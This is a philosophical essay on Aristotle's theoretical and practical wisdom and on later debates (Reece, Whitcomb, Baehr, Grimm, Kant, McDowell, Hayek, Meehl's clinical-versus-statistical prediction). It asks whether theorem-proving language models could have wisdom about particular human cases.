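# Theoretical and Practical Wisdom in Machines That Reason About Abstractions

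## What did Aristotle mean by theoretical and practical wisdom?

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BCE, Aristotle treats theoretical and practical wisdom as two different kinds of excellence of the mind. Theoretical wisdom (*sophia*) combines a grasp of first principles with demonstrated knowledge of the highest things. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is excellence in deliberating about what to do in particular circumstances to live a good life as a whole.

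Large language models now prove major theorems, but they may give poor advice when people ask them whether to leave a job or whether an ageing father can go on living alone. The advice may be fluent and sound in general but wrong for that particular father. This would be surprising if intelligence were a single quantity, but it is less surprising on Aristotle's view, because he thought that theoretical and practical wisdom deal with different things and that people acquire them in different ways.

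A large language model ("model" for short) is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every fragment of a word that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the settings slightly so that the fragment that actually came next would have got a higher probability. After many repetitions on an enormous body of writing, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. In a second stage, the developers train it by reward. The model produces whole answers, something scores them, and the procedure shifts the settings to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic pass-or-fail check, such as a proof checker or a software test, in which case developers call it a verifiable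 reward. No such check exists for personal advice, such as advice about somebody's father.

### The five states

Aristotle opens Book VI by criticizing his own earlier advice. He had told his readers to aim between too much and too little, as right reason directs. He now says that this is true, but that someone who knew only this would still not know what to do, just as someone who asks which medicines to take learns nothing from being told to take whatever the medical art prescribes.

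Aristotle divides the reasoning part of the soul according to what it reasons about. The scientific part considers things that cannot be otherwise, such as the fact that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, while the calculative part considers things that can be otherwise, such as what a city decides or what a sick man eats. He separates the two because, he argues, to deliberate is to calculate, and nobody deliberates about what cannot be changed. The work of both parts is to reach truth, but in the calculative part that truth must agree with right desire because, he says, intellect by itself "moves nothing".

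He then lists five states in which the soul possesses truth. He leaves out opinion, because an opinion can be false.

Demonstrated knowledge (*episteme*) deals with what is necessary and therefore eternal. A teacher can pass it on, and whoever has it can prove what he knows from its starting points. Aristotle adds that the knower must know the starting points better than the conclusion, or else he has his knowledge "only incidentally". Someone who has memorized a theorem but takes its axioms on trust does not yet have *episteme*.

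Every science must start from first principles that cannot be proved, because proving every premise would lead to an infinite regress or a circle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle and Mathematics* explains. The state that grasps these principles is *nous*, which W. D. Ross translates as "intuitive reason". Aristotle identifies it by elimination. He rules out *episteme* because it consists in proving things, craft and practical wisdom because they deal with what can be otherwise, and theoretical wisdom because it includes proofs of some matters and so is more than a grasp of principles. The mind reaches *nous* by induction from cases.

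Craft (*techne*) and practical wisdom both deal with things that can be otherwise, but craft is about making and practical wisdom is about doing. A builder aims at a house, which is separate from the act of building, whereas good action is its own end. Aristotle adds that in a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who cannot help it. A joiner who deliberately cuts a crooked joint has lost none of his skill, but someone who knowingly chooses badly shows that he lacks practical wisdom. The practically wise person deliberates well about the good life in general, not merely about health or strength. Aristotle's model is the statesman Pericles, because he could see what was good for himself and for people at large.

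Theoretical wisdom combines two of the other states, *nous* and *episteme*, and is directed at the things "highest by nature". Aristotle excludes human affairs from these because man is not the best thing in the world; the heavenly bodies, for example, are far more divine. He adds that what is good or healthy differs for men and fishes, while what is white or straight is always the same. Theoretical wisdom is therefore the same everywhere, but practical wisdom varies with the creature whose life is in question. That is why people called Thales and Anaxagoras wise but not practically wise. Aristotle still ranks theoretical wisdom higher. He says practical wisdom gives orders for the sake of theoretical wisdom, not to it, as medicine gives orders for the sake of health.

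### The light-meat example

For Aristotle, practical wisdom must take in both universals, which are general truths about a whole kind, and particulars, which are the individual things and situations one meets. It must include particulars because it results in action, and action always deals with them. In his example about diet, someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to produce health than someone who knows that light meats are digestible and wholesome but not which meats are light. He makes a similar point about doctors in the *Metaphysics*.

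The complete reasoning, which neither man has, would run like this:

> Light meat is wholesome.
> Chicken is light meat.
> So: serve the patient chicken.

Later commentators call reasoning of this shape a practical syllogism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, its major premise names some good to be achieved, and its minor premise locates that good in the situation at hand. In *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, Aristotle says that two premises about what to do end in an action, whereas two premises of a science end in seeing a truth. For example, a man who thinks that every man ought to walk, and that he is a man, walks at once. A man who needs a covering, and thinks that a coat is a covering, sets about making a coat, starting with whatever has to be done first. The mind does not stop over an obvious premise, so someone who thinks walking is good for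 men does not pause to note that he is a man.

Scholars disagree about the purpose of these examples. The traditional view is that they show how humans deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* argues that they illustrate something more basic, which is how perceiving a desired thing sets an animal moving. It also points out that the phrase "practical syllogism" is not Aristotle's. On both views, the light-meat example requires a desired good and something that connects that good to what is here now and within reach.

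The first man lacks that tie. He may be able to explain at length why light meat digests easily, but given beef, pork and chicken, he can only guess which to serve. The second man's reasoning is shorter (chicken is wholesome, and here is a chicken), and every part of it connects with something he can pick up. He can feed his patient well when there is chicken, but he cannot say why chicken is wholesome, and he has no rule to apply if the market has only partridge.

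Translations differ on how much the second man knows. In Ross's, he knows only that chicken is wholesome. In the Standard Ebooks translation of Book VI, *The Intellectual Virtues*, he knows that it is "light and wholesome". Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, also includes "light and", though the Greek she prints has the words for it in brackets. With the extra words, the man knows the middle step of the reasoning but not the general rule above it. Without them, he has no notion of lightness, and the contrast with the first man is starker. On both readings, he is better off than the first man. Jimenez also observes that the example comes from medicine, which is strictly a craft. She takes this as a sign that Aristotle saw no sharp division here between making things well and acting well, since both require judging the particulars of a situation.

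General knowledge is still useful. Aristotle says the practically wise should have both forms, "or the latter in preference to the former". On Jimenez's reading, which is the more natural one, they should have knowledge of both the universal and the particular, or of the particular if they can have only one. One translation, *Philosophical wisdom*, takes the two forms to be theoretical and practical wisdom, but that fits badly with Aristotle's preceding sentence, which is about meats and chicken.

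The example leaves out a further step. Chicken is itself a kind of meat, so a cook still has to see that the thing on the table is chicken. Aristotle comes to this in the next chapter, with a case about water. Deliberation can fail because a man does not know that all heavy water is bad, or because he does not know that this water is heavy. He cannot learn the second fact from a proof and has to perceive it. Aristotle compares this kind of perception to seeing that a figure is a triangle, and distinguishes it from seeing a colour or hearing a sound. Later he extends the word *nous* to it as well, so that *nous* grasps both first principles and the minor premise on which an action depends. He therefore advises attending to the unproved sayings of old and experienced people no less than to demonstrations, because experience "has given them an eye".

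### Why the young can be geometers

Aristotle supports his view that the eye comes from experience by observing that the young lack it. Young people become geometers and mathematicians, and wise in such matters, but they do not seem to become practically wise. He explains that practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as universals. Particulars become familiar through experience (*empeiria*), which takes a long time to acquire, however clever the person is.

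Quotations of the passage often stop there, but Aristotle goes on to ask why a boy can become a mathematician but not a *sophos* (a possessor of theoretical wisdom) or a student of nature. He is now comparing mathematics with two theoretical pursuits, natural science and *sophia*, rather than with practical wisdom. His answer is that the objects of mathematics "exist by abstraction", while the first principles of the other two come from experience. The young have no conviction about those subjects and merely say the words, but it is plain enough to them what a mathematical object is.

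Abstraction here means taking away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a bronze triangle. One can study it as bronze, or one can study it as a triangle and ignore its metal, weight and age, since no proof about triangles depends on them. Ancient and medieval readers mostly took what remains to be a stripped-down image in the mind, while most modern ones take it to be the ordinary object, considered in one respect only. Both readings explain the boy's success. A figure scratched in the sand is all he needs, because the question leaves out everything a longer life might have taught him about bronze or sand.

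Unlike geometry, nature cannot be learned from a single figure drawn in the sand. Jimenez cites the *Posterior Analytics*, where Aristotle says that perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing make up a single experience, and experience gives rise to the universal, the first principle from which a science starts. Elsewhere Aristotle gives the example of astronomy, where people found the demonstrations only after they had adequately grasped what happens in the sky. But he says in the same passage that experience supplies the starting points of every science, which ought to include geometry. The contrast with mathematics may then be one of degree, between a few drawn figures and years of observation, though Aristotle does not say so.

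The remark about conviction is the strangest part of the passage and probably the most useful. The boy's sentences about nature may all be true, but in the Standard Ebooks edition he is said to "repeat propositions" that he does not really believe. He fails the earlier condition on *episteme*, because his starting points are no better known to him than what he derives from them. Jimenez connects this failure with a passage in Book VII, where Aristotle says that people who know better but give in to appetite can still talk like those who know, as can a man asleep or drunk who recites verses of Empedocles. Aristotle adds that beginners in a science string its phrases together without yet knowing it, because the knowledge has to become part of them and that takes time. On Jimenez's account, conviction also steadies a person against temptation and bad arguments.

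Practical wisdom requires more than experience. Aristotle distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to achieve any goal one sets oneself, good or bad. Virtue of character makes the goal the right one, and he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Jimenez uses his comparison of two kinds of soldier to show that a person can have one part of practical wisdom without the other. Professional soldiers have the experience to tell real dangers from apparent ones and to know what resources they have against them. Citizen soldiers have been well brought up and understand why standing firm is noble, but they often need orders from men with more experience of fighting. She argues from this that habit gives a person the right goals, and experience gives the ability to recognise and achieve them in a particular case. Other scholars, including John McDowell, hold that a good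 upbringing already contains a primitive form of practical wisdom, which makes the two sources hard to separate. The soldiers are good evidence for Jimenez's view, since each group has what the other lacks.

Skill in mathematics, then, is not enough for *sophia*. Aristotle does call young geometers wise (*sophoi*), but in the sense in which people call Phidias wise for his sculpture. He had already distinguished this wisdom in one field from being wise in general, which requires knowing the highest things and holding their first principles with a conviction that only experience gives. We can call what the young geometer has abstract competence, meaning reliable performance on general, well-defined problems such as proofs. A model that proves a theorem has shown abstract competence. On Aristotle's account, it could have a great deal of that and neither kind of wisdom, like the boy who is good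 at geometry but has not lived long enough to judge a particular case, and who says true things about nature that he does not yet believe.

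## Can a mind have theoretical wisdom without practical wisdom?

Aristotle's examples of theoretical wisdom without practical wisdom are Thales of Miletus, who held that everything comes from water, and Anaxagoras of Clazomenae, who held that the first principles of things are infinite in number. Aristotle writes that people call such men wise but not practically wise when they see that the men don't know what is to their own advantage. Their knowledge was remarkable, difficult and even divine, but useless, because they were not looking for human goods.

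Most interpreters conclude that Aristotle thought a person could have theoretical wisdom and exercise it reliably without having practical wisdom. Reece (2023) calls this the Divergence Thesis in *Theoretical and Practical Wisdom*. He argues that the thesis is false, and that interpreters accept it because of a single passage that supports it less than it seems to.

The passage is weaker evidence than it looks. The translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) has "we say", but the Greek verb means "they say", so Aristotle may be reporting a common opinion that he does not fully share. It is also unclear whether the two men meet his own standard for theoretical wisdom, which requires a grasp of the true first principles. In the *Metaphysics* he criticizes thinkers who, like Thales, derived everything from one kind of matter. And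 in the *Politics* he tells a story in which Thales looks after his own advantage very well. When people reproached him for being poor, Thales foresaw a large olive crop, hired all the local presses cheaply in winter, and rented them out at harvest for whatever price he liked. But a single profitable scheme shows only cleverness, and Aristotle thinks practical wisdom requires more than that.

The usual reading of this passage is probably still the better supported one. Aristotle cites Thales and Anaxagoras to support his own claim that theoretical wisdom concerns the highest things and practical wisdom concerns human goods. He would have little reason to use the common opinion about them if he thought it false.

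### What contemplation requires

Reece also has a positive argument, based on what contemplation demands of a human being. As Orna Harari summarizes it in Scripta Classica Israelica (2024), contemplation implies regulating one's passions and requires excellent use of the practical intellect, so it implies practical wisdom. The argument has some force, since an astronomer who drinks too much to observe the sky will not understand much about the stars.

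Harari calls Reece's arguments "of varying strength", and this one has a gap. The astronomer needs enough self-control and planning to protect his work, but Aristotle's practical wisdom covers the whole of a good life. He could protect his work and still judge poorly how to treat his wife or whether his city should go to war. Reece could close the gap with the doctrine that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, but then the argument is only as strong as that doctrine. In the preface to *Aristotle on Happiness, Virtue, and Wisdom*, which contains the chapter, he writes that those who see the most fundamental truths "are the very same people as those who act best toward others". He offers this as an observation, without a study to support it, and most people who have worked in a university could name a counterexample.

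At the end of Book VI, Aristotle says that practical wisdom serves theoretical wisdom as medicine serves health. Wood (2011), in *Contemplating the Beautiful*, cites the passage for the view that practical excellence is somehow necessary to prepare the way for theoretical excellence. This would support Reece only if the same person needed both, but the comparison implies just that somebody must have practical wisdom, not necessarily the person who contemplates. A man can be healthy without knowing any medicine if he has a good doctor. Similarly, a man might contemplate all his life because his city has good laws and his household runs smoothly, and the practical wisdom that made this possible would belong to the legislators and to whoever runs the household.

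*Aristotelian Practical and Theoretical Dispositions* (Shirvanian, 2026) describes such a division of labour. The great statesman, who has every virtue of character to the highest degree, arranges the city so that others can contemplate, but running it leaves him no time to do so himself. Shirvanian's examples are Alexander the Great as the statesman and, as the contemplator, Aristotle, who could not take part in Athenian politics because he was a resident foreigner. But this point is about time and resources, so a contemplator might still have practical wisdom on a smaller scale. In the acknowledgements, Shirvanian concedes that the existence of one teacher contradicts the claim.

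Whether theory improves practical judgment is a separate question. Walker (2013) argues in *Rehabilitating Theoretical Wisdom* that it can. He distinguishes knowing that an action is right from knowing why it is right. Good upbringing and experience can teach a person which actions are right, while a philosophical understanding of human nature and the human good deepens the person's knowledge of why. He expects someone with this understanding to notice more of what matters as circumstances change, and to resist temptation and bad advice better through being able to explain what is wrong with them. Walker does not claim that theoretical wisdom is necessary for either benefit, only that there are good reasons to use it.

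However, the benefit depends on the subject. Walker grants that understanding what kind of thing an imaginary number is would help practical virtue only extremely indirectly. His main support is also an analogy, with a doctor who judges better because she understands the human body scientifically. The doctor is already experienced, so the example shows that theory can sharpen the judgment of someone who has seen many patients, but not that it could replace seeing them.

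### Two people equal in practical knowledge

Contemporary philosophers argue more about whether theoretical wisdom is wisdom at all than about what Aristotle thought. Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, thinks theoretical wisdom is wisdom, and supports this with a thought experiment. Two people, A and B, know equally well how to live. A also has all of the best kind of non-practical knowledge, whether that is physics, metaphysics or something else, while B has little or none of it. Is A wiser than B? Whitcomb "would certainly say so". If he is right, wisdom cannot consist only in knowing how to live well, because A is wiser than B without knowing any more about how to live.

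He then asks whether B is more foolish than A. The answer seems to be no, since almost everybody lacks deep scientific and philosophical knowledge and most people are not particularly foolish. But foolishness is in some sense the absence of wisdom, so if B is no more foolish than A, then A should be no wiser than B. Whitcomb answers this by distinguishing two kinds of wisdom. Talk of foolishness makes people think of practical wisdom, which A and B have equally, while talk of wisdom makes them think of theoretical wisdom, which A has more of.

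According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shane Ryan rejects the intuition about A, denying that someone who does a bit better at chemistry, say, is intuitively any wiser. But in Whitcomb's stronger case, A knows everything and B almost nothing, and it is hard not to feel some inclination to call A wiser. A more serious problem is that A and B have equal practical knowledge. The case can therefore show that theory adds to the wisdom of a person who already has some idea how to live, but not that theory is enough to make someone wise who has no idea, which is how people saw Thales.

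Whitcomb's definitions do cover such a person. Practical wisdom is knowing how to live well, theoretical wisdom is deep understanding, and neither definition mentions the other. To be theoretically wise in chemistry, for example, is to know the fundamental structures and laws well enough to explain particular things that happen in laboratories and in the wider world. Whitcomb drops Aristotle's *nous*, which he takes to be rational intuition, because a physicist can have deep knowledge that comes from experiment. (The objection loses much of its force if the mind reaches first principles through experience, as Aristotle says in the *Posterior Analytics*.)

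He also separates practical wisdom from good conduct. He argues that a sage whose medication has left him too depressed to care about living well could still give good advice. He also argues that Mephistopheles must know how to live well, since he knows exactly what advice will make Faust live badly.

### Wisdom in one domain

Jason Baehr, another defender of theoretical wisdom, thinks the line between the two kinds is harder to draw than it looks. Baehr (2012), in *Two Types of Wisdom*, rejects several accounts of the distinction in favour of a more complex one. In a manuscript that Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, quotes, Baehr makes all wisdom relative to a domain. To be wise in a domain, a person must:

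1. know what is basic or fundamental in it;
2. understand how its other elements relate to the basic ones;
3. be competent at applying this understanding to new or particular contexts or questions that belong to the domain;
4. be disposed to respond appropriately to the judgments that result.

A person can then be wise about a particular domain, such as physics, history or living well, but not wise in general. The third condition matters most here because it makes particular cases part of theoretical wisdom. Someone who can recite the laws of chemistry but cannot say what will happen in a particular flask is not wise about chemistry. But the condition applies only to questions within the domain. A chemist can meet it by explaining what happens in the flask, even if she doesn't notice that her assistant is too tired to hold it safely.

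The same conditions describe practical wisdom when the domain is living well. A person must then know what matters most in a life, see how things like money and health bear on it, apply this to the decision at hand, and respond to the conclusion as she should. In Baehr's scheme, living well has no privilege over physics as a domain.

### Living well as the central meaning

Grimm thinks theoretical wisdom requires practical wisdom. For him, being wise means knowing how to live well, which requires three kinds of knowledge. A wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for obtaining it.

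People learn what is important largely from experience. Someone who thinks that losing his job would be one of the worst things that could happen to him may lose it, struggle through, and realize that losing his friends or his health would have been much worse. Grimm uses an example to show why a person must also know where he stands in relation to what is important. He imagines a man called Smith, who rightly thinks that a loving marriage is important but wrongly thinks that he has one, when his selfishness has been damaging it for years. Smith seems a fool despite his sound general knowledge, because he is wrong about his own marriage.

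Grimm has three objections to treating living well as one domain among many. The first is based on whom people name as wise. In a 2002 study by Delroy Paulhus and colleagues, North American students and adults named intelligent people and wise people. For intelligence they mostly chose scientists, politicians and inventors, such as Einstein, Bill Clinton and Thomas Edison. For wisdom they chose moral and spiritual leaders, such as Gandhi, Confucius and the Buddha. Only Oprah Winfrey appeared on both lists. Grimm argues that if wisdom about physics were on a par with wisdom about living, people would either ask which kind the questioner meant or spread their answers across the kinds, as they might if asked to name a colour.

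The survey is good evidence of what people first think of when they hear the English word, but poor evidence that the word applies to nothing else. Most people asked to name a bird will say a robin or a sparrow before a penguin, even though penguins are birds too.

Grimm also points out that "wise about mathematics" sounds wrong, while "a wise gardener" sounds fine. Baehr's scheme seems to allow both, since mathematics is presumably a significant subject. Grimm's explanation is that a domain calls for wisdom when it is unclear what matters in it or how to achieve what matters. The more a formula can settle a domain's questions, the less the domain calls for wisdom. He thinks mathematics calls for intelligence or insight instead, though someone might be wise in applying it to another field, such as engineering.

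This is the most useful of Baehr's objections because its explanation picks out a real difference, even though the phrase may sound odd only in English. Aristotle could write in Greek that the young become wise in mathematical matters. The explanation puts the limit of wisdom close to the line between problems that have an automatic check and problems that do not. Mathematics has both kinds. A proof is either valid or not, but no formula settles which conjecture deserves ten years of somebody's life, and it seems natural enough to call that choice wise or unwise. Physics and history contain plenty of uncertainty, so Baehr could exclude mathematics from the domains of wisdom and still include them.

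Finally, people say that someone is wise about gardening but not really wise. Grimm argues that if wisdom came only in separate kinds, this would make as little sense as saying that Barbara is a history professor but not really a professor. Baehr can easily reply that people also say a woman with a doctorate in history is a doctor but not a real doctor. They mean that she cannot treat patients, because "doctor" on its own usually suggests medicine. It does not follow that her doctorate is a lesser or borrowed version of a medical degree.

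Grimm models his account on Aristotle's treatment of the word "healthy". Bodies are healthy in the primary sense, and soup and exercise are healthy only because they contribute to the health of bodies. Similarly, "wise" applies first to people who know how to live. Grimm admits that the comparison is not exact. A stock analyst can be called wise because he resembles such people in being able to tell what matters in an uncertain field, but this ability may not help him know how to live.

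Grimm can also explain why A seems wiser than B. A deep understanding of the world is important for well-being, and he thinks that people grow wiser as they gain the things that are important for well-being. But health is important for well-being too, and recovering from an illness does not make a person wiser.

It is also unclear how specific this knowledge of living well has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who differ only in that one knows how to open an emergency airway by piercing the neck. That knowledge can matter enormously for well-being, but it would be odd to call the person who has it wiser. One response is that wisdom concerns only general knowledge of how to live well, and the encyclopedia supports this with Aristotle's remark that the practically wise deliberate about the good life in general. The support is doubtful, because Aristotle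 is contrasting a whole life with single parts of it, and he also thinks the practically wise must know particulars. The encyclopedia also acknowledges that a wise person who knew only generalities could give only limited advice.

### How much theory a wise person needs

Even philosophers who treat living well as central to wisdom disagree about whether a wise person also needs academic knowledge. Sharon Ryan thinks that requiring only justified beliefs about how to live would count too many people as wise, so she also requires justified beliefs about valuable academic subjects. She requires justification instead of knowledge because knowledge must be true, and wise people such as Hypatia, Socrates and Confucius lived when much of what passed for knowledge was false. According to Fileva and Tresan's reply to her, Ryan calls this account the Deep Rationality Theory.

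Shane Ryan answers that Sharon Ryan can raise the standard for wisdom without requiring knowledge of more subjects. If wise people must understand how to live, and not merely have justified beliefs about it, fewer people will qualify. He also argues that a person could be wise, in the distant past or today, while knowing hardly any physics or chemistry. His argument is stronger. Sharon Ryan can say that Confucius had justified beliefs by the standards of his time, but a wise person with no schooling at all remains a problem for her view.

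The two agree that a wise person has very few badly grounded beliefs, and Shane Ryan adds that suspending judgment is sometimes the appropriate response. A person could then be unwise because they are careless about physics, but not because they are ignorant of it.

Sharon Ryan gave up the requirement that a wise person have knowledge, in favor of requiring justified beliefs. She holds that someone trapped in a computer simulation, with excellent reasons for her false beliefs, could still be wise. Grimm objects that Confucius in the simulation would know that friendship is good but would be wrong to think that he had any real friends. Much like Smith, he would be right in general but mistaken about his own situation.

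### A system that excels only at theory

Suppose an AI system understands physics and mathematics better than anyone but has no idea what is good for a person or how to get it. Whitcomb could call it theoretically wise, provided it understood these subjects and did not just produce right answers. Baehr could call it wise about physics if it also handled new problems in physics well and revised its views when the results required it. Models that prove open theorems arguably meet his third condition in mathematics.

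On Grimm's account, the system would be highly intelligent but not wise. Sharon Ryan would not call it wise either, because she requires good beliefs about living as well as about academic subjects. On Shane Ryan's account, its command of physics would not make up for what it lacked.

Aristotle's answer is harder to work out. On the usual reading, a mind can have theoretical wisdom without practical wisdom, but to have theoretical wisdom a system would have to know the highest things as well as theorems, and know them with the conviction that he found missing in the young. Reece's argument rules out the combination in human beings, who have passions to regulate. It does not obviously apply to a machine that has no appetites and works on whatever its users give it. The practical wisdom that kept such a machine at its work could belong to its users, as the skill that keeps a patient healthy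 belongs to the doctor.

Whitcomb and Baehr would call the system wise in some sense, but this gives nobody a reason to take its advice about an ageing father. Whitcomb thinks a theory of wisdom should explain why wise people tend to give good advice, and his explanation depends entirely on practical wisdom. People who know how to live well can work out what someone else should do if they have the right background information. The imagined system does not know how to live well, and its knowledge of physics includes no information about the father.

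Walker would expect theory to help more if it were about human nature and the human good, and added to experience. A system that had read everything written about how to live would therefore be a harder case. It might know what matters in a life and many ways to achieve it, and still be as wrong about the father as Smith is about his marriage.

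## Why does knowing a general rule not settle a particular case?

Someone who knows what matters in general can still misjudge a particular case, and any rule added to help him also has to be applied. Suppose a family agrees that an old man who is no longer safe at home should not live alone. They still have to decide whether their own father is safe. They could add a rule that two falls in six months make a person unsafe, but last week he slid off a chair while reaching for the telephone, and they do not know whether that counts as a fall. A definition of a fall might settle the question, but it would also contain new words that they have to apply.

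Immanuel Kant put this argument in general form in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He separated the understanding, which supplies rules, from judgment, which he defined as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). Logic cannot provide general instructions for doing this, because they would only be more rules, and applying those would take judgment too. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that can be exercised but not taught.

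A doctor, judge or statesman may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still blunder in using them. Kant thought this could happen either because the person lacks the natural judgment to tell whether a case comes under a rule he understands, or because he hasn't had enough practice with examples and real cases. Kant thought only the lack of practice could be cured. He called a lack of natural judgment stupidity, and remarked that very learned men often show it. He thought examples sharpen judgment, but also that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that people who rely on them get used to treating rules as formulas.

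Kant made an exception for mathematics and for his own transcendental philosophy, where one can specify in advance both the rule and the cases it applies to. A geometer does not have to judge whether a figure with three straight sides counts as a triangle before applying a theorem about triangles.

The regress proves less than Kant thought. It shows that anyone who applies rules must at some point apply one without consulting another. It does not show that this ability is mysterious, or that only people can have it. Small children learn to tell dogs from cats without a definition of either, and a model that has learned from examples might have picked up a similar ability, which experiments could test.

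### Can anyone write the exceptions in advance?

Kant's difficulty would arise even with a perfect rule. Aristotle considers a different one in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where the rule clearly covers the case but gives the wrong result. For example, a hospital might send all visitors home at eight, and a woman might arrive from the airport at nine to see her dying brother. The rule clearly applies to her, since she is a visitor and it is past eight.

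Aristotle argues that laws have to be general, but that no general statement is correct about some matters. The lawmaker writes down what holds in most cases, knowing it will not hold in all. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker, because the defect comes from the nature of human action. Equity corrects the law where its generality makes it fail, and the person who corrects it should do what the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that masons used in the Lesbian style of building, which bent to the shape of each stone.

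The hospital could amend its rule to admit the families of dying patients, but then a brother might turn up whom the patient has asked never to see again. The amended rule is also general, so it too will have exceptions. The hospital might still be right to keep the simple rule despite some bad results, since anyone can apply it by checking a clock, whereas a nurse who has to guess what the management would have wanted may favour the visitors she likes. Aristotle does not discuss this danger in the chapter.

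McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, goes further and argues that no amount of amending would make a rule complete, because what a virtuous person knows cannot be written down as a code. For example, a kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact about an action is that somebody has a right to it, even though it will upset somebody else. A person who only avoided upsetting people would then act wrongly. A truly kind person must therefore also recognise what fairness requires and, by the same reasoning, what every other virtue requires, so a code for kindness would have to cover the whole of ethics. McDowell thinks that however carefully someone wrote such a code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would seem wrong even to them.

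Some philosophers would object that if there is no formula behind a person's judgments, nothing makes them consistent, and he is making them up as he goes along. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has been told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both our rule and whatever he was doing instead. McDowell isn't casting doubt on arithmetic, but he argues that even there, our confidence that people will go on in the same way rests on a shared human sense of what counts as the same. If that is enough for arithmetic, the lack of a formula is not a special reason to distrust moral judgment.

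This answers the objection, but it does not prove that a moral code is impossible. To support that stronger claim, McDowell mostly appeals to how implausible a code should seem "to an unprejudiced eye". His argument might well be compatible with a modest code that lists things that always count for or against an action, such as a promise or a friend's distress, without specifying which should prevail.

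McDowell's account of action shows how much such a list would leave out. He describes someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. The person's concern for friends explains this choice once he has seen the friend's trouble as the important fact about the evening. Other facts could have engaged other concerns, and McDowell denies that anyone could rank those concerns in advance for every situation. Which fact stands out to a person reflects his idea of how to live.

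He also explains that a pupil learns this when someone shows them a few instances and talks a little about why each was the thing to do. The pupil then handles new instances correctly because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life. A language model does not share that nature, but it has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who do. McDowell's argument leaves open whether that writing is enough for a model to handle new instances correctly.

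### Facts that no general source contains

These arguments all concern what people do with facts they already have, but the economist Friedrich Hayek was more interested in who has the facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he pointed to another kind, "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", in which almost every individual has some advantage over everyone else. For example, one person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, and a shipper earns his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty.

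Hayek argued that the planners could not get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to ignore small differences between things to count them together. Two half-empty ships are the same in a table of unused cargo space, even if only one is in the right port on Thursday. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That man also needs to know something about the rest of the world, but often very little. If a tin mine closes, the people who use tin need only see that its price has risen.

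According to this argument, even a planner with perfect judgment would go wrong. The argument has weakened in one respect since 1945, because a shipping company can now record a ship's empty hold in a database within minutes. It still applies to facts that nobody records because nobody yet knows they will matter.

### Formulas against experts

The argument so far favours leaving decisions to an experienced person who is close to the case. But psychologists have repeatedly compared such people with simple formulas, and the people have done badly.

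Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of the cases undecided.

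A 1943 study compared counsellors' predictions of college grades with those of an equation that used only a student's aptitude score and high school record. The counsellors had both of these, as well as personality tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in a 1954 book. He scored one for the experts, but after later critics corrected that result, the statistical method had done at least as well as the experts in every study. Grove and Meehl report an analysis of 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a clear win for either side when the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were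 roughly level. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, gives the full analysis and puts the average advantage of formulas at about 10%.

In most of these studies, the experts had all the information that went into the formula, and more. Their experience made little or no difference to how well they did against it. This is a problem for Aristotle's advice to listen to the old and experienced. Part of the explanation is that experts weight the facts poorly and apply even those weights inconsistently from one case to the next, whereas a formula always treats the same facts the same way.

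Someone still has to supply the facts to which a rule is applied. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly predicted 90% of the patients who went into remission, while psychiatrists predicted 52%. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patients, so the psychiatrists observed well enough for the scale to work but were worse than the scale at combining their observations.

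Somebody also has to decide which group to place a person in. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. An actuary could start with white men aged 75. Meehl's damaged heart valve raises the figure, his daily five-mile walk lowers it, and his enlarged heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is correct for its group, and ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable figure. But stability is a matter of degree, so somebody must still judge how much is enough, which is the problem Kant raised.

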